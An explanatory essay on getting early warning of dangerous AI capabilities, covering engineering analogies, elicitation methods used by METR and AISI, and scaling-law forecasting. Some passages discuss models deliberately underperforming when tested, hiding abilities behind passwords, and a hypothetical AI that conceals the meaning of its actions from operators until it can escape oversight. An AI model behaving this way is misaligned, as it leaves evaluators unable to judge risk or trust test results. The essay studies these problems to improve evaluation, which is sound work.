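The German engineer von Schlippe introduced an early version of this in 1935. He shook the aircraft at its natural frequencies and plotted the size of the response against airspeed, expecting it to climb towards infinity at the flutter speed, as a neutron count does at criticality. German engineers used the method successfully until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 airliner fluttered and crashed during testing. The theory was sound, but the probable causes were inadequate equipment for shaking the aircraft and for recording its response, which can hide a loss of damping.

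Even with better instruments, testers may get no warning of flutter. It often begins when the frequencies of a bending movement and a twisting movement, which normally differ, converge as the aircraft speeds up. The damping may hold steady or even improve until the two frequencies nearly match, and then collapse over a small range of speed. The aircraft in the example might therefore flutter at 420 knots with no sign of it in the readings up to 400.

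In 1964 the engineers Zimmerman and Weissenburger proposed a measure called the flutter margin, which combines the damping with the frequencies. It tends to fall more steadily than damping as speed increases, so engineers can extrapolate it from lower speeds. Zimmerman and Weissenburger could construct it because they had a theory of how the two movements interact. Without that theory, they would have had no reason to prefer it to damping, the more obvious measure.

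American rules for airliners account for both problems. Designers must show, largely by analysis, that the aircraft will not flutter at speeds up to 15% above its design dive speed. Flight tests go up to roughly the dive speed and must show that damping does not fall sharply as speed increases. These tests check the analysis at speeds that are safe to fly, and designers rely on the analysis for higher speeds.

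The results also apply only to the aircraft as the pilot flew it. Bombs or fuel tanks hung under a fighter's wing change how the wing vibrates, so engineers have to reconsider flutter when they approve new combinations. A similar problem arises when a language model gains a tool after its developer has finished testing, though the developer is less likely to know about the change than an air force is to know what its aircraft carry.

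### The reaction missing from Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test named Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it produced 15 megatons.

The fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which absorbs a neutron and splits into helium and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen. The tritium then fuses with deuterium and releases most of the fusion energy. The designers treated the other 60%, lithium-7, as nearly inert. But a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron, and a hydrogen bomb produces a great many of these fast neutrons. So the lithium-7 supplied extra fuel and extra neutrons to split the uranium around it.

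Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands in the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, one of whom died that September.

No earlier American test had given the designers much chance to notice the mistake. Their previous large hydrogen bomb, tested in 1952, used liquid deuterium as fuel and no lithium. Experiments with slow neutrons would not have revealed the mistake either, because the reaction needs fast ones. A laboratory could have measured how lithium-7 responds to fast neutrons without exploding anything, but only if someone had thought it worth measuring. The designers also couldn't raise a bomb's output in small steps, as reactor operators can by pulling a rod out six inches, so they could not fully compare prediction with result until the bomb exploded.

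The same test series also produced an error in the other direction. About five weeks after Bravo, a device called Koon yielded 0.11 megatons when its designers expected about 1. They had a detailed theory, excellent instruments and some of the best physicists in the world, but they had no way to find out, at a safe scale, whether the theory had left something out.

### An hour earlier

Yudkowsky uses the Chicago pile as evidence that a prototype may give almost no warning. Christiano had written that merely very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI. In their 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky replies that there was an almost critical pile before the critical one: "Yes, one hour earlier." People had experimented with nuclear systems before that, but got little net power from them. He says the Wright brothers also built prototypes, but not ones "that flew but 80% slower". He sees the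 same flaw in the claim that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, because a reactor's output at a *k* of 0.999 is nothing like its output at 1.001.

He is right about the output. If one source neutron arrives per generation, a pile with a *k* of 0.999 contains about 95 neutrons after 100 generations, and one with a *k* of 1.001 contains about 105. After 10,000 generations, the first has settled at 1,000 and the second has almost 22 million. "One hour" is not an exaggeration either. By the U.S. Department of Energy's timeline, the count last levelled off about five minutes before Fermi ordered the final withdrawal. Anyone waiting for a reactor that produced a tenth of the useful power would have seen one only after the threshold had passed. The example of the chimpanzees without spaceships supports a similar point.

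But the people in the squash court were watching the neutron count, not waiting for useful power. The count had been rising for two weeks, and they could predict which layer would make the pile critical days before they laid it. Yudkowsky himself had made this point in a 2008 essay that appears in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book. He wrote that Fermi was safe because he could calculate, and that students at the university would have been in danger if Fermi had merely assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56. Power that doubles every minute, with nothing to slow it, grows from half a watt to half a megawatt in 20 minutes.

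The Wrights' case is similar. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from published figures, so they built a wind tunnel and tested around 200 small model wings. Their 1902 glider performed much better, and from its lift and drag they could work out how much thrust a powered machine would need. The Flyer first flew on 17 December 1903, covering 120 feet in 12 seconds. The earlier gliders had been useless as transport, but a competent engineer who had read the brothers' notebooks in late 1902 would have had about a year's notice that powered flight was close.

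Yudkowsky's examples are therefore a good argument against treating a product's usefulness as the warning sign. They are a much weaker argument that a jump can't be foreseen, because in both cases the builders were measuring a quantity that governed the result and was already changing. His more serious objection is that AI may not have such a quantity. He calls the pile an inexact analogy because each neutron generation repeats the last, whereas each improvement to an AI has to be new, which makes it hard to find a common unit for the improvements.

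Notice also depended on the observer, and the people of Chicago had none of the days of warning that Fermi had. Goodyear made a square balloon to enclose the pile without learning what the balloon was for. Arthur Compton, who ran the project, decided not to ask the university's president for permission to run the experiment in the middle of a city. Compton explained, in an account that Anderson quotes, that the president could not judge the hazard independently and could only have refused.

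### What a useful prototype test requires

Five conditions separate the tests that gave useful warning from those that did not. The builders must know a governing variable, a quantity that determines when the threshold comes, and be able to measure it below the threshold. Their steps must be small enough that no single step can take them from safety to disaster, and they must be able to stop. The test must also resemble the conditions of use.

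| Condition | Chicago pile | Flutter tests | Castle Bravo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing variable | *k* | Damping, or better the flutter margin | Yield model omitted a reaction |
| Measurable beforehand | Yes, from the neutron count | Usually, but damping can collapse late | Possible in a laboratory, but missed |
| Small steps | A layer, then inches of rod | Small increases in speed | One full-size explosion |
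| Ability to stop | Cadmium rods | Slow down, if there is time | None after firing |
| Resemblance to use | The same pile | The same aircraft, until its load changes | Full-size device, but no earlier test of its fuel |

AI developers can take small steps by saving and testing copies of a model during training, training smaller versions first, and adding tools one at a time. Competition tempts them to skip some of this, though Fermi's team believed it was racing Nazi Germany and still took a count every shift. But a small increase in computing power could still bring a large increase in ability. Adding one layer of graphite was a small step because Fermi knew roughly how much it would add to *k*.

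A developer can also stop, up to a point, by halting a training run or withdrawing a model from its own servers. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows that a leading company will sometimes do so. But no one can recall a model's weights once strangers have downloaded them. A developer also needs an advance agreement, like Anderson's promise, about who may take the next step and on what evidence. Without one, the people running the test have to resist the temptation to go ahead while the test is under way.

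It is more doubtful that AI has a known governing variable. A model's loss is the obvious candidate because, as scaling laws describe, it falls predictably as developers use more computing power. But physicists knew from the definition of *k* that the threshold lay at exactly 1, while nobody has a comparable theory of the loss at which a model becomes able to, say, break into a well-defended network. Different abilities may also have different thresholds. A list of a system's components can't replace such a theory. Yudkowsky points out that AlphaGo, the program with which DeepMind beat the best human Go players, contained very little new technology compared with earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in how well programs played.

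Developers also probably cannot always measure a dangerous ability before it arrives. The Chicago pile produced a neutron count from its first layers, and its builders could extrapolate the inverse count to zero because it started well above zero. A model that fails all 100 attempts at a task gives testers much less information. They can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 3%, but a rate of 2% would call for very different preparations from a rate of one in a million. Another measurement, such as partial progress on the task or a change inside the model, might provide a warning if somebody could show that it leads to the ability. Otherwise, testers may get reassuring results even when the ability is close, like a pilot whose damping readings look healthy at 400 knots.

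AI developers have most trouble meeting the condition that a test resemble actual use. Users add tools, instructions and scaffolding that the developer never tried, and some models do worse under evaluation than elsewhere. Yudkowsky describes a more extreme possibility in which an AI can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It would then have a reason to behave well, but only until it could hide everything. The operators would see good behaviour right up to that threshold and might take it as evidence that their methods were working. Tests can mislead even when an AI is less calculating than this. Fermi did not have this problem with uranium, because he could assume that the pile would respond to the last foot of rod according to the same physics as before. An AI tester has to establish that a model's performance in the test is close to the best it can do.

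## Finding out what a current model can do

If a model breaks into a test network, it can break into that kind of network. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have misread the instructions, refused to try, run out of computing power or needed a tool it didn't have.

*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between how well a model did on a test and how well it would have done with better elicitation. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because nobody knows how well the model would do with the best possible elicitation. Testers can only improve their methods and see how far the score rises.

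Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, cites a 2023 experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which small changes to a prompt's format moved some models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A tester could therefore report that the same model does very badly or very well, depending on the format used.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) define a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is unreasonable if it effectively supplies the ability itself. For example, a fair test of a model's French could ask it to imitate a professional translator, but could not include a French dictionary in the prompt. They point out that this definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks an ability, since there is always another prompt to try.

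### An ability that ordinary prompts missed

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) observed a latent capability as it formed. They trained a small image generator on 2,048 pictures each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then prompted it for small blue circles, which were not in its training data. To draw one, the model had to combine what it had learned about size and about colour.

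The researchers trained the model five times and tested copies saved along the way. With ordinary requests, some runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, and the others failed. Two other methods, asking for a stronger blue and adjusting the model's internal numbers for the desired concepts, each worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps, but not before.

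A tester who gave ordinary requests to a copy from step 7,000 would have reported that the model couldn't combine the two concepts, but asking for a slightly bluer circle would have shown that it could. The model apparently lacked the link between the request and the ability. When the researchers took the request-reading component of a successful finished model and put it into earlier copies, those copies began to succeed at about the same point in training as they had with the unusual methods.

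The delay can be much longer. In a similar experiment with photographs of celebrities, the model still did not produce a woman wearing a hat in response to an ordinary request after two million training steps. Adjusting its internal numbers produced such pictures from around step 500,000.

The experiment used simple images, and a language model's abilities are harder to separate into concepts like size and colour. The researchers also knew which combination to look for. Still, the experiment shows that an ability can exist long before ordinary use reveals it, which nobody could establish about the people of Jebel Irhoud.

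### From the task to the prompt

METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work autonomously, has published a detailed procedure for elicitation. It calls its recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set out its own checklist in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* in July 2025. A year later, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The three documents are similar enough to combine into one sequence of steps.

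Testers first write down which ability they want to measure and what will count as success, and they set some tasks aside for the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for improving the method and 20–30% for the result. Without this separation, testers can mistake luck for skill. Suppose a tester tries 50 prompts on the same 25 tasks, and every prompt has a true success rate of 20%. The best prompt will typically score about 40% by chance.

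They then remove what METR calls spurious failures, which have little to do with ability and are easy to fix. For example, a bug may cut off the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds or submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. Fixing other failures involves a trade-off. A model that checks every step may run out of budget on long tasks, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes elsewhere.

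METR lets testers repair spurious failures even during the final test, either by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the task as a success. Testers may try to fix real failures only on the practice tasks. They can treat trade-offs either way. This is generous to the model, but someone trying to misuse the model would also fix a problem like a truncated prompt. METR considers it a sign of manipulation if a tester's decisions about which runs to exclude or repeat lower the score.

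The next step is to improve the prompts. AISI's checklist includes asking the model to plan, to break the task into parts and to reason step by step. Park and colleagues mention an early example, in which language models did badly on several tasks in a large benchmark until other researchers asked them to write out their reasoning. Testers read records of failed runs, fix the most common problem and repeat. METR would let testers stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing.

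Finding out what a model can do takes time, and an outside evaluator may not have enough. In 2024 METR had about ten days with OpenAI's o1 models before their release. Small changes to the scaffolding were still producing large gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so METR could not confidently say how capable the models might be.

### Tools, budgets and repeated attempts

A model that can run a program will find mistakes that it would miss if it only read the code. METR's minimum set-up gives the model a command line, room to reason step by step and a way to keep track of long tasks. Testers also have to decide how much computing power the model may use. They usually set this budget in *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

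McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested how much the token budget affects a model's results. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five sets of tasks in programming, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and added earlier results from two sets of hacking tasks. Budgets ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens per run. In the main experiment, they were 10 to 1,000 times the usual size, and a model could submit up to 999 answers. The model received feedback on whether each answer was correct in half the runs, and only confirmation that its answer had been received in the rest.

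Repeated submissions helped on every set in the main experiment. Larger budgets helped a great deal in mathematics and hacking but much less in medicine. AISI attributes this difference to computing power helping most when a model can check its own work. A hacker finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, but a doctor may not find out for weeks whether a diagnosis was right. Newer models usually gained more than older ones, so a tester who keeps the same small budget will increasingly underestimate new models.

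Evaluators often measure repeated attempts with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

In practice *p* is unknown, but a tester who sees *c* successes in *n* attempts can estimate pass@*k* as 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The formula gives the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* include at least one success. With 4 successes in 20 attempts, pass@5 is about 72%.

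Pass@*k* is misleading when guessing is easy. Someone who guesses at random on a four-option question has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. The measure also assumes that a person or program can recognise the successful attempt.

### How much can fine-tuning recover?

If prompts and tools are not enough, testers can *fine-tune* the model, which means training it a little further on examples of the task. This matters most when the public can download the model's weights or a thief could steal them, because other people could then fine-tune it too.

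Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well this works on models whose hidden abilities were already known. They trained language models to answer at the level of a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Then they fine-tuned the models without the password and compared the results with how the models performed when given it.

In programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one subject often recovered hidden performance in others too, even when they had different passwords.

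Poor demonstrations were a more serious problem. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked models outperformed it but often remained well below their known best, however many examples they received. This matters for tests of leading models because developers may have no good examples of a task that only their newest model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

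Reinforcement learning with no demonstrations, only a signal for whether each answer was correct, recovered most of the hidden ability in programming. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

These results may be too encouraging, because the researchers had trained the models to be good at exactly these tasks. That may have made the hidden ability easier to recover than one nobody put there deliberately. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds that a model might do a task better with a strategy people don't use than by imitating them, in which case even excellent human demonstrations would not elicit its best performance.

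### How many prompt tokens does an ability need?

Fine-tuning can teach a model new abilities as well as reveal existing ones, and the two are hard to distinguish. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, leaves the model unchanged. An algorithm adds a few artificial tokens to the prompt and adjusts them until the model does as well as possible on the task. These tokens are lists of numbers rather than words, so they can carry much more information than ordinary text.

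The number of tokens needed measures how far the model is from the ability. If *L*(*n*) is the model's loss on the task with *n* optimised tokens, and *T* is the highest loss that counts as success, the distance is the smallest *n* for which *L*(*n*) ≤ *T*. The table gives the losses for a very small model with 70 million weights.

| Optimised tokens | Loss when repeating one token | Loss when predicting chess moves |
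|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 2.99 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.0002 | 1.31 |
| 64 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 512 | – | 0.99 |

Four tokens were enough for nearly perfect repetition. The chess score kept improving up to about 512 tokens, but not beyond that. If a loss of 1.2 counts as success at predicting chess moves, the 70-million-weight model needed 64 tokens to succeed and a 160-million-weight model needed only 16, among the prompt lengths Nordby tried. An observer could look for the same pattern in a dangerous ability. If the number of tokens needed fell from 500 in one model to 50 in the next and 5 in the one after, ordinary users might soon find a prompt that worked.

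The chess result also calls for caution, because even the best-scoring model struggled to produce legal moves. The optimised tokens had probably taught it more about how people write down chess games than about how to play. The measure can therefore mislead when the score that defines success doesn't reflect the skill being tested. Most of Nordby's training runs also stopped before the prompts had finished improving, and none of the models had more than about 1.1 billion weights. Only a developer, or an evaluator with access to the weights, could use the method on a leading model.

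### Comparing with a ceiling

A score of 55% might mean that the model is limited or that nearly half the tasks are broken. Testers can find out which by giving the same tasks to skilled people. If the people solve 60%, the model is close to the highest achievable score. If they solve 95%, the tasks are sound, and the shortfall comes from the model or the elicitation.

A stronger model can serve the same purpose. If it scores 80% with the same tools, those tools do not prevent a high score. But this can't show that the weaker model has reached its own limit, because each model may need a different prompt. METR also suggests trying the procedure on a well-known model and on a password-locked one. If the procedure fails to find an ability the testers know the model has, they have little reason to trust it when it finds nothing in a new model.

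The final report should state the remaining uncertainty. A confidence interval accounts for chance in the choice of tasks, but not for tools and prompts that nobody tried. METR therefore asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and recommends that another team later try to prove them wrong. METR's *autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that testers may miss a weakness that someone else could easily fix, or excuse a real failure as spurious.

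Models may also recognise that they are being tested without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Some may underperform on purpose, so a low score is weaker evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous.

### Is it 20% or 70%?

Suppose an evaluator has 100 tasks that were not used to improve the method. In each, a model must find a security flaw in a program and prove it by making the program crash. With a plain prompt and one attempt per task, the model solves 20.

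The success rate over ten attempts also depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. If the model always solves the same 20 tasks and never solves the others, ten attempts still give 20%. If it has a 20% chance on every task, ten attempts give 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Any other spread falls in between, so the evaluator has to run the extra attempts to find out. Suppose the results are as follows.

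| Set-up | One attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 20% | 45% |
| Better prompt, debugging tools and larger budget | 40% | 70% |

An observer who wants warning of a dangerous ability should record 70%, the share of tasks the model solved within ten attempts, because an attacker can make ten attempts as easily as the evaluator and can tell from the crash which one worked. With 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 78%. The observer should also record the number of attempts, the tools and the budget, and note that the true figure may be higher.

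The 40% figure should appear beside it, because some attackers get only one try. If a failed attempt would alert the defenders, succeeding once in ten attempts is much less useful to them. A company deciding whether to let the model repair its software unsupervised should also look at the 40%. The 20% mostly reflects the evaluator's first prompt, so it would be a poor guide in either case.

### Does reasoning training create abilities?

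Developers test the base model before they train it with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. Whether they can use those tests to anticipate the finished model's abilities depends on whether this training creates new abilities or makes the model use its existing ones more reliably.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, used pass@*k* to compare openly available base models with versions that had been through reinforcement learning. The trained versions were far better on a single attempt, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. In one comparison, each model had 1,024 attempts at each of 30 problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition. The base model solved 23 problems, including all 19 that the trained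 version solved. The researchers concluded that this training had made the models more reliable at finding solutions already within the base model's reach, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

One objection is that the base models may have been guessing. Answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand and usually found at least one sound solution. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used another AI model to grade the reasoning as well as the answer. When only well-reasoned answers counted, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model even with very many attempts.

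Another objection is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It succeeded on some tasks where the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains tended to be largest on tasks the starting model did poorly on.

A third experiment suggests how both sides could be partly right. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply one operation to the result of another. The model learned to do this with combinations it had never seen, including some longer than any in its training. A test before the reinforcement learning would have found the individual operations, but not the ability to chain them.

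If Yue and colleagues are right, observers can learn early what reasoning training will bring out by sampling a base model many times. An ability that appears in 2% of attempts has a more than 99% chance of appearing at least once in 256 attempts, and an observer who saw it could reasonably expect training to make it much more common. This would help explain why GPT-4o and o1 have very different abilities despite having the same pre-training loss, because many attempts by the base model might have shown part of what o1 would do reliably. The approach requires an automatic way to check answers, and rare abilities take many attempts to find. One that appears once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 attempts to find with 95% confidence.

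If the replies are right, the base model's pass@*k* is not an upper limit, and observers have to keep testing throughout reinforcement learning. On balance, the evidence suggests that short training mostly makes existing successes more frequent, while longer or more varied training can produce new combinations. A few successes from a base model are therefore a useful warning, but finding none does not show that the finished system will lack the capability.

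### How large is the gap?

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gave an influential early estimate of how much models gain from prompting, tools, scaffolding, choosing among several answers and fine-tuning on better data. It reviewed published results and compared the gains by how much more computing power training would have needed to produce the same improvement. For example, if a model with a calculator matches one trained with ten times the computing power and no calculator, the calculator is worth a factor of ten.

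Most of the reviewed methods were worth more than a factor of five, and some more than twenty. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. These figures apply to particular methods on particular benchmarks, and multiplying them together would be wrong because two methods may fix the same weakness. AISI's 2025 protocol still gave a range of five to twenty.

Recent estimates more often vary the computing power a model uses while working on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures hacking ability by *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Many researchers use a success rate of 50%, but AISI uses 80% in this paper. The leading models had a horizon of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Testing only at the smaller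 budget would have underestimated the horizon by a factor of about seven.

A small token budget limits models most on longer tasks, because the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Even the largest budget tested may be too small. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and finds that each tenfold increase in computing power brought roughly the same gain, with no levelling off.

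A small token budget also distorts the measured trend. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget, they would double about every 2.9 months with the larger one. This is worse for an observer than a constant error, which would not change the measured rate of progress.

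No single correction factor would fix this, because the effect of extra tokens depends on the test. On AISI's medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, so extra tokens made almost no difference. AISI's remedy is to test at several budgets and publish the whole curve. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score there is a lower limit on what the model can do.

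### After release

An elicitation gap can widen after a model's release, even though its weights stay the same, because methods improve and falling prices let more people afford large token budgets. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, notes that people have sometimes discovered latent capabilities long after release.

Any test result therefore needs a date as well as a budget. Suppose a developer measures 40% on a dangerous task in January, and in December the same weights score 65% with a better scaffold. The January test underestimated the model's capability by at least 25 percentage points. The developer should lower its estimate of how much warning the January result gave, and allow for a similar error in tests of its next model.

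Evaluators can measure this error regularly by retesting old models with new methods. AISI also sees elicitation as a possible forecasting tool, because what a current model can do only with an elaborate set-up may indicate what later models will do more easily. Evaluators who work hard to elicit a current model's capabilities may therefore learn something about the next model, provided that someone later checks whether the forecast came true.

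## Predicting the next model from smaller ones

Training a leading model is so expensive that developers first try to predict how it will perform, using much smaller models trained by the same recipe. Developers can predict its loss, or average error on text, very well, but they are much worse at predicting its abilities, especially those that none of the smaller models has.

### The scaling formula

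A *scaling law* is a formula that researchers fit to small models and use to predict the loss of a larger one. The version OpenAI used for GPT-4 is:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

*C* is the computing power used in training, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted numbers. Because *b* is negative, the first term shrinks as *C* grows, and the loss approaches a floor, *c*. The floor exists partly because no model can predict with certainty how a person will finish a sentence.

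Suppose *a* is 2, *b* is −0.222 and *c* is 2, with *C* measured in multiples of the smallest run. The smallest run has a loss of 4.0. Ten times the computing power lowers it to about 3.2, a hundred times to 2.72 and a million times to 2.09. Each tenfold increase removes about 40% of the remaining gap between the loss and its floor of 2.

Another common version, which Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022, has separate terms for the model's size and the amount of training data. It helps developers decide how to divide a budget between the two.

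Neither formula contains a term for any particular ability. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a valuable ability may affect only a small share of that text. Suppose answers to arithmetic problems make up one in every 10,000 tokens. If the model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.1, the probability it gives to the right token rises from 5% to 90%. Its overall loss falls by only 0.0003, too little to notice on the curve.

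### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known use of a scaling law. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company predicted the model's final loss very accurately by fitting the law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would write short Python functions, using a set of problems called HumanEval. For this it used models with at most a thousandth of the computing power, and a second formula:

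average of −log(pass rate) = *αC*⁻ᵏ

The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, and *α* and *k* are positive fitted constants. As *C* grows, the right-hand side approaches zero and the pass rates approach 100%. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were accurate for most of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

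For an observer, the problems OpenAI left out matter more than the accuracy of its prediction. OpenAI fitted the formula only to problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once, because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. It therefore showed that it could predict how fast an existing ability would improve, but didn't show that it could predict when a new one would appear. The GPT-4 Technical Report also says that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam on which GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%, but it doesn't mention anyone predicting this improvement in advance.

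One trend even reversed. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest, collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the model reads about a bet and its outcome and must judge whether the bet was a good decision given the odds. The outcome had misled larger models more often, so anyone extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse, but it did much better.

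### Do abilities appear abruptly?

A year earlier, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had collected dozens of emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic through several tenfold increases in training computation, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models improved on the same test only at about 10²³ operations, so someone using the GPT-3 results to predict when LaMDA would improve would have underestimated the computation needed by a factor of about five.

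Observers also misread the failures. In one test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a later Google model with the same basic design, succeeded after being trained with about eight times the computing power. Anyone who had accepted the developers' explanation would have expected no progress without a redesign.

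In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is 10 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

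| Accuracy per token | Average tokens right out of 10 | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises by less than a quarter from top to bottom, while the last column rises more than eightfold. Errors in real answers aren't independent, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that GPT-3's arithmetic results roughly followed this pattern. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, instead of counting only perfect answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. They also tested the models on many more questions and found that even the smallest sometimes got the whole answer right.

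They then examined the emergent abilities that Wei had listed from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only when the option the model rates most likely is the right one. Both rules are very common, so the concentration is weaker evidence than it looks. They showed the effect more directly by choosing a scoring rule strict enough to make ordinary image-processing networks appear to gain abilities abruptly.

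If this explanation is right, an observer could have predicted some of the jumps. Suppose a model's error rate per token halves with every tenfold increase in computing power, from 40% to 20% to 10%. Its success rate on ten-token answers then rises from 0.6% to 11% to 35%. A tester who gives the first model 100 problems has a better than even chance of seeing no successes. Someone who tracks the error per token could predict all three success rates from the first model's error rate and the rate of improvement.

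### Why the strict score may still matter

The usual reply is that people often need the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong character may not run, and an attack on a computer network that gets nine of ten steps right may achieve nothing. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) points out that in many practical and policy settings, the measure people care about may itself change abruptly. A smoother measure can help predict the jump, but it does not make the consequences more gradual.

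Finding the smoother measure in time is also difficult. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), the computer scientist Tianshi Li objected that Schaeffer's team had not explained how to predict which measures would jump, or when. Researchers can easily score addition digit by digit, but it is less clear what units they would use to score a successful deception.

Some jumps also remain under a different scoring rule. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same data and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. On eight sets, performance improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, made up of school and professional exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, the researchers also measured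 the probability the model gave to the correct option, which can change gradually. This probability stayed flat until the loss fell to about the same level, then began to rise.

They did find that one measure, the *Brier score*, improved before the threshold. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. But a model can improve its Brier score by becoming less overconfident, without getting any better at identifying the right answer. On a question with four options, putting 100% on a random option scores 1.5 on average, while putting 25% on each option scores 0.75. This weakens one of Schaeffer's results, because his team used the Brier score to argue that some of LaMDA's jumps were illusory. It doesn't affect the results on arithmetic.

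A further complication with multiple-choice tests is that the score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this as the reason the scores are so hard to predict. A model that gives the right option 40% answers correctly if the other three get 20% each, but fails if one of them gets 45%. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities for the wrong answers will change too.

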